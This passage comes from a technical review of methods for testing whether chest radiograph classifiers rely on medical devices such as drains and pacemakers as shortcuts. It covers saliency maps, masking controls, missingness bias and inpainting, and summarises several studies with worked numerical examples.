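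For example, in a radiograph of 320 by 320 pixels, the mask for a drain 6 pixels wide and 160 pixels long covers 960 of 102,400 pixels, or 0.94 per cent. If the drains in pneumothorax images receive 3 per cent of the attribution on average, *E* is 3.2. If the same masks, copied onto pneumothorax images without drains, receive 2.4 per cent, *E* is 2.56 there. The ratio is only 1.25, so most of the concentration came from the location rather than the drain, and the *E* of 3.2 is weaker evidence than it looks.

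The remaining 25 per cent still might not come from the tube, because patients with drains differ in other ways, such as having air under the skin. Enrichment also doesn't measure the absolute size of the attribution. In a class activation map without negative cells, 3 per cent of the attribution is 0.15 logits if the score is 5 logits above the constant *b*, but 0.03 logits if the score is 1 logit above it.

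### A thin tube on a coarse map

A more basic difficulty is that Grad-CAM maps are too coarse to outline a drain. With a 320-pixel image, the last layer of Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 has 10 by 10 cells, each 32 pixels wide. If the radiograph shows 35 cm of the patient, each cell covers 3.5 cm, while the drain in the example is less than 7 mm wide.

Suppose the drain runs straight down through five cells, and the edge of the collapsed lung runs parallel to it, about a centimetre away, in the same five cells. Suppose also that the network responds only to the lung edge, as it should, and that all the attribution falls evenly on these cells. They contain 5,120 pixels, so the drain mask receives 960/5,120 = 18.75 per cent of the attribution, and its enrichment is 20. A network that responded only to the drain could produce the same map, with the same bright colour on the drain. Enlarging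 the map smoothly only spreads the colour into the neighbouring cells.

Device-free images help somewhat. If the network responds to the lung edge, the copied masks should receive similar attribution in pneumothorax patients without a drain, and the ratio should be close to 1. This comparison works only if the lung edge is in about the same place in both groups, which is doubtful when the drain has been re-expanding the lung.

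A pacemaker's metal box is easier to interpret on a saliency map than a tube is. It is larger and lies below the collarbone, well away from most of the heart's outline, so even a coarse map can separate it from the heart. The lead that runs from the box into the heart is thin, so it is still hard to separate from the anatomy around it.

### What a highlighted device supports

A Grad-CAM map that highlights a drain supports only the claim that the part of the grid around the drain contributed positively to the score in that image. If the ratio to device-free images is well above 1 across many patients, the drain is a plausible cause, but the map does not establish that it is one. Nor does the map show how large the device effect is or in which patients it occurs.

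SHAP comes closer to a device effect, because it does compare scores with and without a region. The two-cue models from the previous section show how far this goes. Suppose that hiding the drain or the disease works perfectly, and that the image shows both. SHAP's value for the drain is then

φ(drain) = ½ [*f*(drain only) − *f*(neither)] + ½ [*f*(both) − *f*(disease only)]

This is the average of the device effects in healthy and diseased lungs, which can differ widely:

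| Model | Device effect in healthy lungs | Device effect in diseased lungs | SHAP value of the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Either cue is enough | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Both cues are needed | 0 | 6 | 3 |

SHAP gives the drain some credit in all three models, including the either-cue model, where erasing the drain from a diseased image does not change the output. But it assigns the drain the same 3 logits in a model that falsely flags every healthy patient with a drain as in one that never does.

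A map that leaves the drain uncoloured is even weaker evidence, because the model may still rely on the drain. When the drain and another cue are each enough to produce a high score, the gradient can be close to zero because the score has already levelled off. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so a device that lowers the score disappears from the map. A network can also carry information about the tube into cells some distance away. Before taking an uncoloured drain as reassuring, a tester should check that the method can find drains. Many models trained on CheXpert also have an output for "support devices", and the map for that output ought to highlight the tube. If it does not, the uncoloured drain on the pneumothorax map is no evidence that the model ignores the drain.

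### Tests in which the right answer was known

Concern about irrelevant objects on radiographs goes back at least to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 radiographs from three institutions to test how well pneumonia networks carried over from one hospital system to another. According to Pahde and colleagues' summary, the networks could predict which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of such cases, states that pneumonia models rely on the metal tokens visible in different hospitals' images. This is a stronger claim, because a network can encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to score pneumonia.

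In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones and recalculated the map. A map that barely changes cannot be evidence of anything learned in training. According to Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, commonly used gradient-based methods failed some of these basic checks.

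Grad-CAM did pass the weight test when Chapagai and colleagues ran it on 200 radiographs. After they randomised the final layer, the new maps had an average correlation with the old ones of 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for a vision transformer, a network that processes the image as a sequence of patches. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight the wrong area.

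Adebayo and colleagues later planted irrelevant cues in images and got results that seem to conflict. According to Sun and colleagues, many methods revealed the background in a 2020 study of bird and dog photographs with misleading backgrounds. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tried four gradient-based methods on hand and knee radiographs and concluded that they were ineffective. The studies used different images and methods, so they may not disagree. The later paper also concerns unknown cues, and someone who suspects drains and has masks of them faces an easier task than someone who must notice an unexpected cue.

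*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines of ten findings on CheXpert images, including support devices. The maps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. For devices, this kind of benchmark tests whether the map for the "support devices" output highlights the device, which is the check recommended above for drains that a map leaves blank. It doesn't test whether a model relies on devices to predict disease, because it compares the map for a disease output with outlines of the disease.

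Sun and colleagues studied the problem most similar to that of devices. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert images and added one of three cues to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive training images: a hospital tag in a corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting strip that hid the lower part of the image. The test images contained the same cue in the same proportion. AUROC rose with the proportion, reaching almost 1 when every positive image had the cue, so the usual performance figures did not reveal that the networks relied on it.

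They then applied five methods to a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, and measured what share of the cue's pixels fell among the 10 per cent of pixels with the highest attribution. A random map would score about 0.1. To judge whether the maps were right, they had to know that the model relied on the cue, so they used an edit test and scored only images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the cue.

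SHAP did best of the five. It found the tag very well but had trouble with the vertical lines, perhaps because a small tag fits inside a superpixel and a long line does not. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model had learned the cue. Attri-Net, a network that bases its predictions on maps it generates itself, gave the most balanced results and was the only one to show the lines in a form people could interpret. But because it is a separate model, it can't be used to inspect an existing one.

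Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can "reliably identify faulty model behavior". This seems too strong for detecting reliance on drains with SHAP, because SHAP struggled with the bright lines, which look more like tubes and wires than the other two planted cues do.

### The three-hospital study of 2026

The largest recent test, by Chapagai and colleagues, was more about whether a saliency map can be used to detect that a particular prediction is wrong than about what the model relies on. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH ChestX-ray14, then tested both on 25,554 radiographs from the hospital that supplied the training images, Stanford, and two hospitals in Hanoi counted as one site. Each model made 303,768 decisions, covering twelve findings per image (eight at Stanford).

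They first checked where the maps pointed. On 520 findings from Stanford that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5 per cent of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1 per cent with the transformer, compared with 88.8 per cent for the radiologists. Results varied greatly by finding. DenseNet-121's maps located 96 per cent of enlarged hearts on the NIH images but only 5 per cent of thickened pleura on those from Hanoi. The brightest point of the transformer's maps never fell on a pneumothorax in the NIH set. A map would have to separate a drain from the lung edge at the pleura.

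The methods also disagreed. For the transformer, Grad-CAM's enrichment of the chest correlated at most 0.22 with that of LIME or SHAP, while LIME and SHAP correlated moderately with each other (0.51 to 0.62). For DenseNet-121, LIME disagreed with the other two. A tester who tries several methods will therefore often find a map that highlights a drain, and can show only that one.

Chapagai and colleagues then tested whether enrichment of the chest region could separate correct positive calls from false ones. For DenseNet-121 on NIH images, it could not (AUROC 0.48), while the model's own confidence did somewhat better (0.65). In Hanoi, enrichment carried some information, but in the opposite direction from the weak relation at the NIH, so adding it to an error detector calibrated on NIH images made the detector worse in Hanoi. Across both models and all sites, the results rule out that adding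 enrichment to such a detector improves AUROC by more than 0.011.

This is good evidence against using heat maps as a safeguard for individual predictions, but it does not show whether a model relies on devices. The region was the whole chest, so a model that looked only at drains would still have had high enrichment and a map that seemed plausible. Detecting errors would not necessarily reveal reliance either. In a test set where most pneumothoraces have a drain, a model that detects drains will be right about most of them for the wrong reason, and even a perfect error detector would have no reason to flag those cases. The poor localisation is still relevant to devices, because a method that often misses the disease cannot be trusted to distinguish the disease from a tube beside it.

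### Overlays of features inside the network

A newer kind of overlay shows what activates one internal feature, rather than what contributes to the score. Fel and colleagues made these overlays for CheXpert using RAD-DINO, a pretrained radiograph network that they left unchanged. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert RAD-DINO's internal numbers into 12,288 features, only 64 of which are active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated images with pneumothorax from the others. For each feature, they took the five training radiographs that activated it most and marked the patches where it was most active.

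A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described and scored the marked structures. When told that chest drains were the suspected shortcut, it attributed 24 features to tubes or drains. When asked in a second prompt for any cue that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax, with no mention of drains, it picked out 38 features. These included 18 of the 24, along with others that marked ECG leads, printed text and image borders.

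These overlays are good evidence that RAD-DINO encodes drains. They do not show that a pneumothorax score depends on any of the marked features, because an overlay shows where a feature is active, not what it adds to the score. How the features were selected does not show this either. In the training images, every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did, so a feature that separated the two groups could have responded to the pneumothorax or to the drain.

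Fel and colleagues also intervened, but on groups of features. They used the selected features to sort images into likely "drain" and "no drain", then found the directions in the internal numbers that separated the two groups. They trained a simple classifier on top of RAD-DINO with a penalty for depending on those directions. Without the penalty, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of disease and drain was 33.3 per cent. Training on balanced data raised it to 56.0 per cent, and several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded that. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so the difference between 33.3 and 56.0 per cent is about six patients.

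The improvement suggests that the directions accounted for much of the shortcut. It does not show how much any single highlighted feature, such as the one the language model described as the oblique course of a drain, contributed to the original score. Determining that would require removing that feature alone and measuring the change in the logit.

### Maps as a way to find suspects

Saliency maps are most useful for suggesting cues nobody had thought of, whereas researchers must already suspect a cue before they can run an edit test. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 on radiographs used side markers, annotations and image borders, according to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) credits interpretability methods with exposing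 the problem. Maps also leave the radiograph unchanged, so they are an easy way to screen thousands of images before anyone edits one.

Pahde and colleagues describe how to do this systematically. One method groups the heat maps of a single class by similarity and shows the unusual groups to an expert, who decides whether the model is using an irrelevant cue or a valid but rare sign. Grouping heat maps works best for cues that always appear in the same place. It found the black circle in skin images, but rulers, which can lie anywhere, were scattered across the groups. Grouping by the network's internal relevance scores brought the rulers together. These results suggest that pacemakers should be easier to find by grouping heat maps than drains, which enter the chest at different points and angles.

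The search can also correct device labels. Pahde and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise pacemakers from a network's internal activations and ranked CheXpert images by its score. The highest-ranked images without a pacemaker label contained pacemakers that the annotators had missed.

This kind of search can miss a very common shortcut, because the shortcut no longer looks unusual. Pahde and colleagues saw this with a timestamp artificially added to endoscopy images and with noise added to heart recordings. Neither clearly stood out as an outlier. In the test set of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, four fifths of the pneumothoraces had a drain. If a model relied on drains there, maps centred on the drain would form the largest group, and the unusual maps might be those of patients without one.

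*ExSum* (2022) points out that people who see a watermark highlighted on a few radiographs usually conclude that the model will respond to it on any image that contains it, but the maps cover only those few radiographs. A tester who finds a drain highlighted on a map should therefore measure the device effect on images from other patients, including some whose maps did not highlight the drain.

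## Masking devices and regions

The quickest way to attempt that measurement is to cover the device and score the radiograph again. This doesn't require knowing what lies behind the device, and a short program can do it for thousands of images. But covering a drain leaves a blank stripe across the chest, and few models have been trained on images like that. If the score falls, the cause could be the loss of the drain, the loss of the lung edge beside it, or the stripe itself.

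### From a sliding window to a device mask

A tester who has no device masks can move a blank square over the whole image:

1. Record the logit for the untouched radiograph.
2. Blank out a square in one corner, for example 32 by 32 pixels, and record the new logit.
3. Move the square by half its width and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
4. Colour each position by how far the logit fell.

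On a 320 by 320 pixel radiograph, this takes 361 runs of the model. The result looks like a saliency map, but its colours show actual changes in the score rather than derivatives.

A sliding square works well for a compact object, such as a pacemaker's metal box, but badly for a tube. If a drain is 160 pixels long and runs straight down the image, the square hides at most a fifth of it at a time. If the network responds the same way to the visible part, its output won't fall much at any position of the square, and the map will wrongly indicate that the network doesn't rely on the drain. This is another example of the either-cue model, with two stretches of the same tube as the two cues. A larger square hides more of the tube, but also more of the lung.

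A mask drawn on the device hides all of it at once. Let *m*ⱼ be 1 for pixels inside the mask and 0 elsewhere, and let *b*ⱼ be the value that fills the gap. The masked image is

*x*′ⱼ = (1 − *m*ⱼ) · *x*ⱼ + *m*ⱼ · *b*ⱼ

and the masking effect is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), which is positive if covering the device lowers the score. The mask has to cover every device of the kind under test, since a second drain left in view can keep the score up.

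### Fill, margin and shape

A region masked in black can look like the air of a pneumothorax, so a black stripe near the chest wall could raise the pneumothorax score by itself. Filling the region with the dataset's average grey avoids that confusion. However, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out, this hardly changes pixels that were already close to the average, which may include those of a faint tube over soft tissue. Random noise removes the tube more reliably but adds a texture that no X-ray machine produces.

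Blurring leaves the image looking more natural because it removes less. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, could still roughly tell what everyday photographs showed after blurring them all over. Larger objects keep more of their contrast. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels leaves about 24 per cent of the contrast along the middle of a tube 6 pixels wide, but about 91 per cent at the centre of a pacemaker 40 pixels square, which still shows as a bright lump below the collarbone. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object more generally that a model that tolerates blur or noise may still rely heavily on the object underneath, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the model ignores the object.

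No fill for the masked region is neutral, except perhaps realistic anatomy. It is sensible to run the test with at least two different fills and to distrust an effect that changes sign between them.

The margin around a masked tube should be wide enough to hide the tube's edges but narrow enough to leave the nearby lung visible. If 320 pixels span 35 cm of the patient, one pixel is about 1.1 mm. For a drain 6 pixels wide, a margin of 3 pixels on each side is then enough to allow for small errors in the outline. A margin of 10 pixels, or 11 mm, would cover a lung edge 1 cm from the tube. A rectangular box can cover much more of the image. If the drain covers 960 pixels and lies at 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it covers about 13,800 pixels, or 13 per cent of the image. In a patient with a pneumothorax, such a box could easily hide the disease along with the device.

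A tight mask has a different fault, which is that a tube-shaped hole still looks like a tube. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a mask's shape alone can reveal the class of an image, and measures the leak with mutual information. If *C* is the class and *M* the mask, then

*I*(*C*; *M*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *C*)

where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. Suppose that half the images in a test set show pneumothorax, that tubes are as common as in the data of Li and colleagues (74 per cent with pneumothorax, 11 per cent without), and that someone masks every tube. *H*(*M*) is 0.98 bits for the mere presence of a mask, and *H*(*M* | *C*) is 0.66, so the mask still carries 0.32 of the 1 bit needed to settle the diagnosis. That is exactly what the presence of a drain carried before the masking.

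If a model's score does not change after a drain is tightly masked, the model may ignore drains, or it may treat the blank outline as one. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) prevents the mask's shape from leaking this kind of information by choosing masks without regard to the image or its label. A device test cannot do this, because its mask has to cover the device. Leakage also remains a problem in general work on heat maps, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a separate evaluation designed to limit leakage through the pattern of removed pixels.

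### When the network responds to the blank area

Jain and colleagues call the systematic distortion that blanking causes "missingness bias". They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday images in 1,000 classes, and removed 16-by-16-pixel squares a few at a time. For one of their two main models, a ResNet-50, they blacked out the squares. The other was a small vision transformer of similar size, which turns each square into a "token", so they left out the tokens for the removed squares.

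As more squares were masked in black, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which are somewhat plausible labels for a picture full of black squares. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least relevant squares were masked first, so the loss of useful content cannot be the main reason for the changes. With a quarter of the image masked, most of its predictions had little to do with the original subject. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

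Replacing black with average colour, random colours or coloured noise made little difference, and blur reduced the bias without removing it. The transformer showed much less bias than the ResNet even when the squares were blacked out, and less still when they were dropped.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the pattern of removed regions can affect a model's accuracy more than what those regions contained. Removing random squares lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most important regions first. The important regions tend to be close together, so removing them leaves one large hole, while removing scattered squares leaves a pattern that resembles a maze.

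In an experiment that comes close to a device test, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still listed the same other objects. The transformer's lists changed less than the ResNet's. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence for dropping tokens, and it probably is, but the ResNet might also have relied more on people as a clue to the objects around them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations without a model whose reliance on people is known.

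These findings come from everyday photographs, mostly with far more of the image missing than a drain covers. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same kind of bias in medical images. Their transformer correctly detected a tumour on a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy after they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, blanking pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when they spared the central patches where a tumour was most likely to be. A chest model with the same tendency would lower its pneumothorax score whenever someone masked a drain, so it would appear to rely on drains even if it did not. A tendency to raise the score could hide real reliance.

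### Repairs that leave the model alone

Dropping tokens is the natural way to mask a device in a vision transformer, but it is imprecise for a thin tube. Testers usually drop every patch that the mask touches. With patches 16 pixels wide, the 160-pixel drain touches between 10 and 22 of them, depending on how it falls on the grid, so the test removes three to six times the drain's area. This may also remove a lung edge a centimetre away. The remaining tokens keep their position labels, so the network may still be able to detect the line of missing patches.

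Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking for convolutional networks, which applies the mask at every layer. Before each layer, it fills a narrow band inside the masked area with averages of the neighbouring visible values, to avoid a sharp border that would trigger the filters. It discards results that depend only on the masked area, and finally averages over the visible area alone. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 stayed above 70 per cent accuracy with up to half of the image squares masked. Layer masking requires access to the network's internal layers, which a hospital testing a commercial product will rarely have.

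Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the model frozen and correct its output. They apply a linear correction, *Wz* + *b*, to the model's scores *z* on masked images, fitted to bring the predictions back towards those for the untouched images. This reduced the bias on their medical image sets, which included CheXpert, and often did as well as retraining. The bias grew with the share of the image removed, so they recommend a separate correction for each share.

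This correction learns to restore the original prediction, so fitting it on images with masked drains would teach it to remove the effect that a device test is meant to measure. Random masks cause a milder version of this problem when they happen to cover a drain. It would be safer to fit the correction on masks that avoid devices and cover about as much of the image as a device does. The smallest masks that Sridhar and colleagues used covered a sixteenth of the image, several times the area of a drain.

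### Retraining on masked images

If blank areas confuse a network because it has never seen them, one can train it on images that contain them. According to Jain and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2018 and called it "remove and retrain". The procedure deletes pixels from the training images, trains a new network of the same design, and measures its performance on images with the same kind of deletion. Jain and colleagues tried a version that removed a random half of the squares during training. This largely eliminated the ResNet's bias and made little difference to the transformer, which had little bias to begin with.

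Retraining on masked images, however, does not show whether the original model relies on devices. Suppose a hospital has a pneumothorax model with an AUROC of 0.90 that responds only to drains. Its engineers mask every drain, train a new network on the masked images and get 0.88. The new network had no drains to learn from, so its score shows that the images contain enough other information to detect most pneumothoraces, even though the hospital's original model still responds only to drains.

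A large fall after retraining would be no easier to interpret. It would mean that this network, with this amount of training data, could not use the rest of the image to replace the drains. The original model might have used the drains, or it might have performed badly for reasons no one noticed. According to Jain and colleagues, the method's inventors acknowledge that the retrained network is a substitute and that findings about it may not hold for the original.

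Retraining on masked images also lets the network learn from the mask's shape. If masking each drain leaves a black tube, and most black tubes belong to patients with pneumothorax, the new network can use the tubes to predict pneumothorax, just as the old one used the drains. The AUROC then stays high, and the engineers wrongly conclude that drains never mattered. Random squares are not correlated with the diagnosis in this way. Developers who expect to run masking tests could blank out random regions when training the model they will deploy, then test that model directly instead of retraining a substitute. However, Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that such training is not enough to stop a network from relying on mask shape.

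### Radiographs with the lungs removed

The most striking masking result on chest radiographs comes from Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, who hid the lungs rather than the devices. They used 93,203 frontal images from PadChest, a large Spanish dataset, with lung outlines that another network had drawn. The labels covered an enlarged heart, pneumonia, partial lung collapse (atelectasis), pneumothorax and fluid around the lung (effusion). They prepared the images in five ways:

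| Version | What remains visible |
|---|---|
| Full | The whole radiograph |
| No lungs | Everything outside the exact lung outline |
| No lungs, box | Everything outside a rectangle around the lungs |
| Only lungs | Everything inside the exact lung outline |
| Only lungs, box | Everything inside the rectangle |

DenseNet-121 networks were trained on each of the five versions of the images, and each network was tested on all five. When training and test images had the same masking, the AUROC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, including for models that were never shown the rectangle around the lungs. For pneumonia, models trained without the rectangle reached at least 0.74. A simple statistical model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray projection got 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using more than those three facts.

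Because these results come from retraining, they show only that the image outside the lungs contains information about the diagnosis, which a network can learn if it has nothing better. The results for models trained on full images are more worrying. These models had the lungs available throughout training, yet for all five findings they did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. On lungs cut out along their exact outline, their AUROC for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was close to chance or below it.

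Missingness bias may account for part of this, because the two kinds of image hide different areas in different patterns, and an image with only the lungs loses the whole surrounding body. Sourget and colleagues did not blank an equal area elsewhere as a control, but they did widen the masks step by step. Performance on images with only the lungs came close to that on full images once the visible area extended well beyond the lung outline. On images without lungs, performance usually lost most of its strength only when nearly everything was black. Both patterns fit a network that uses structures near the lungs, though the first also fits a network that performs better as the image becomes more normal.

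A radiology resident with five years' experience read 75 of the images, three for each combination of finding and masking. The resident spotted 2 of the 35 findings in the images without lungs. Both were in images where the lungs had been cut out along their exact outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are gone. This makes it unlikely that the networks were using ordinary clinical signs in the rest of the image. The comparison is slightly unfair to the resident, who had to answer yes or no, while a network can achieve a good AUROC by ranking images in roughly the right order on slight evidence.

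Sourget and colleagues also tested their models on full images from NIH ChestX-ray14. The models trained on images without lungs did little better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63. The researchers take this as partial support for shortcuts specific to PadChest. But those models had not been trained on images with lungs, so the test changed both the dataset and the presence of lungs. Even the models trained on full images reached only 0.56 to 0.72.

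Lung masking does not isolate the effect of devices, because the area outside the lungs also contains the heart, text, the edges of the image, and signs of age, build and projection. Some of this area also holds legitimate evidence, such as fluid between the lung and the chest wall, which may remain visible after the lungs are removed, depending on how the network outlined them. Removing the lungs also removes only part of a chest drain, which enters through the chest wall and continues over the lung.

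The lung outline can be a clue. In the same study, Sourget and colleagues trained models to detect glaucoma from eye photographs that showed only the optic disc. When they enlarged the masks for only one class, the AUROC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so the size of the visible area was enough to separate the classes perfectly. Rectangles hide the exact shape of the lungs, but not their height and width.

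SHAP maps from the study highlighted a pacemaker in an image that the model scored for an enlarged heart, but also the heart itself. Repeating the comparison on patients with no devices would be a more direct check. If the models still detected effusion in those patients with the lungs masked, devices could not be the explanation.

### Masking an equal area elsewhere

*Mask of truth* had no control mask of the same size in a place where it should not matter. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used two such controls in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested systems that answer questions about a radiograph, such as whether it shows pneumonia. Their masking experiment used 452 cases in which a radiologist had drawn a box around a finding, so the right answer was always yes. They blacked out the box, then a rectangle of the same size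 in the farthest corner of the image, and then one at an anatomically matched position. In 322 cases, the matched position was the mirror image on the other side of the chest. If a mirrored rectangle would have overlapped the finding, they usually shifted it.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed under each mask. The last column gives the percentage for the mask on the finding minus the percentage for the matched control, with a 95 per cent interval. This difference uses only the cases answered under both.

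| System | Finding masked | Corner masked | Matched area masked | Difference from matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 | 19.8 (15.1 to 24.8) |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 5.6 | 15.3 | 18.2 (13.5 to 23.7) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 9.8 | 13.5 | 4.0 (0.3 to 8.0) |
| RAD-DINO with a simple classifier | 6.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 (1.4 to 5.7) |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 40.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | −8.0 (−29.6 to 13.6) |

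Mistral changed its answers more often when the control mask was placed elsewhere than when the mask covered the marked finding, so its first-column figure, the highest of any system, is no sign that it relied on the findings. Qwen's figure also falls, from 17.5 per cent to 4.0, once the control is taken into account. Mistral's interval is wide because it had answered yes in only 25 of the 452 cases. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to everything, so its answers never changed under any mask.

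RAD-DINO may still have used the findings despite its low figure. Lotfinia and colleagues counted only flipped answers, so they missed any drop in the model's score that left it above the threshold. Evidence outside the box also matters. Two radiologists read 100 of the masked cases, with instructions to judge from the rest of the image where necessary. Covering the finding changed 38.4 per cent of one reader's correct answers and 13.3 per cent of the other's. One of them considered only half of the boxes accurate, and for those boxes the figures rose to 62.2 and 24.4 per cent.

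Lotfinia and colleagues masked findings, where a good model ought to change its answer. For a device the hoped-for result is the opposite, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a model gives a radiograph a pneumothorax probability of 0.90, and the tester masks first the drain and then an equal area elsewhere:

| Image | Probability | Logit | Fall in probability | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
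| Original | 0.90 | 2.20 | | |
| Equal area masked elsewhere | 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Drain masked | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 1.79 |

Masking the device lowers the score by 0.18 more in probability, or 0.86 more in logits, than masking the control region. Without the control, the tester would have reported a fall of 1.79 logits, more than twice as much. The original score cancels out of the subtraction, which leaves *f*(control masked) − *f*(device masked). A single control position is weak evidence, because another might have given a control-masked score of 0.85 or 0.70. Testing several positions per image, all with the same mask shape and fill, shows how much the choice of position matters.

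### Why the opposite lung is an imperfect control

The mirrored position is attractive because it keeps the mask inside the chest, at the same height and over similar tissue. A corner is often already black, so blacking it out may do nothing, which is probably one reason the corner masks in the table changed fewer answers.

But the chest is not symmetrical. The heart lies mostly on the left, so the mirror image of a mask over the lower right lung covers part of the heart. Disease can also affect both sides, and a control mask that hides disease makes the effect of interest look too small. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the three vision-language systems at the top of the table kept 81 to 89 per cent of their correct answers under mirrored masks and 94 to 97 per cent under shifted ones. The two groups of cases contained different findings, which may explain some of the gap. For fluid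 in the lungs, which is often on both sides, the matched masks left only 42 to 67 per cent of answers unchanged, compared with 73 to 88 per cent for the corner masks.

With a pneumothorax, the error tends to go the other way and overstate the model's reliance on the drain. A pneumothorax usually affects one side, and the drain is on that side. Masking the drain may hide some of the lung edge, while the mirrored control mask hides only healthy lung. The difference between the two results then includes the effect of hiding the disease, so a model that used only the lung edge would seem to rely on the drain. Placing the control mask on the same side as the drain, at a similar distance from the lung edge, reduces this error if there is room.

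Copying the device mask onto device-free radiographs, as for saliency maps, also deals with the tube-shaped hole. Suppose that a drain adds *k* logits, that its blank outline still produces a share *a* of that effect, and that blanking by itself adds *c*. The logit then falls by

- (1 − *a*) · *k* − *c* in images with a drain
- −*a* · *k* − *c* in images without one

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *k*, the device effect. With *k* = 2, *a* = 0.7 and *c* = −0.3, masking the drain lowers the score by only 0.9 logits, less than half the device effect. The same mask raises the score of a drain-free image by 1.1, and the difference between the two changes is 2 logits. A rise in drain-free images may also mean that the network treats a tube-shaped blank as a tube.

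The calculation assumes that *a* and *c* are the same in both groups and that the mask hides equally useful anatomy in each. As with saliency maps, the second assumption is doubtful if the lung edge lies in a different place in undrained patients. In that case, the result still includes some of the effect of the disease.

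## Removing devices with inpainting and diffusion models

A blank stripe where a drain used to be can change a model's score by itself. Inpainting instead fills the stripe with what the radiograph might have shown without the tube. The masking formula stays the same, except that a generated value *g*ⱼ replaces the constant fill:

*x̂*ⱼ = (1 − *m*ⱼ) · *x*ⱼ + *m*ⱼ · *g*ⱼ

The result is again *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̂*). This equals the device effect only if the model responds to the filled region as it would to real anatomy and the fill keeps any sign of disease that was there.

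### Learning to fill a tube-shaped hole

Nobody has a second radiograph of the same chest at the same moment without the drain, so a network cannot learn to remove devices from before-and-after pairs. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LightRefine-PCXR*, get round this by starting from children's radiographs that contain no device:

1. Pick at random a device outline that technicians traced on another child's radiograph, and delete the pixels inside it.
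2. Let a ready-made inpainting network fill the hole.
3. Compare the fill with the deleted pixels, and train a second, smaller network to correct the errors.

To remove a real device, the software deletes the pixels inside the device mask, so neither network receives the covered part of the tube. It copies all other pixels unchanged, which preserves a lung edge beside the tube if the mask does not reach it. If the lung edge runs underneath the tube, the software deletes that part of the edge too, and networks trained mostly on healthy lungs may fill the gap with healthy lung. Losing the edge would then lower a pneumothorax score for a reason unrelated to the drain.

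The usual accuracy figures for inpainting make the fill look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the typical error per pixel (the root mean square error, RMSE) on a scale of 255 grey levels:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

With their correction, LaMa, a convolutional inpainting network, reached 43.7 decibels, or an error of about 1.7 grey levels. This error is averaged over the whole radiograph, although only pixels inside the mask can be wrong. If the mask covers 2.7 per cent of the image, the median share that devices occupied in *PCXR-Copilot*, the error inside it is about 1.7 / √0.027, or 10 grey levels. Devices in those images differed from the surrounding tissue by an average of 29 grey levels, so an error of 10 is not negligible.

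A fill with a higher PSNR can even be worse for this purpose. When Jiang and colleagues trained the second network only to match pixel values, PSNR rose to 44.6 decibels, but the fill was visibly smooth and blurred. Adding loss terms for edges and texture lowered PSNR by 0.9 decibels and made the result more realistic. A blurred stripe along the path of an erased drain is the kind of cue that a tester is trying to remove.

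### What device suppression leaves behind

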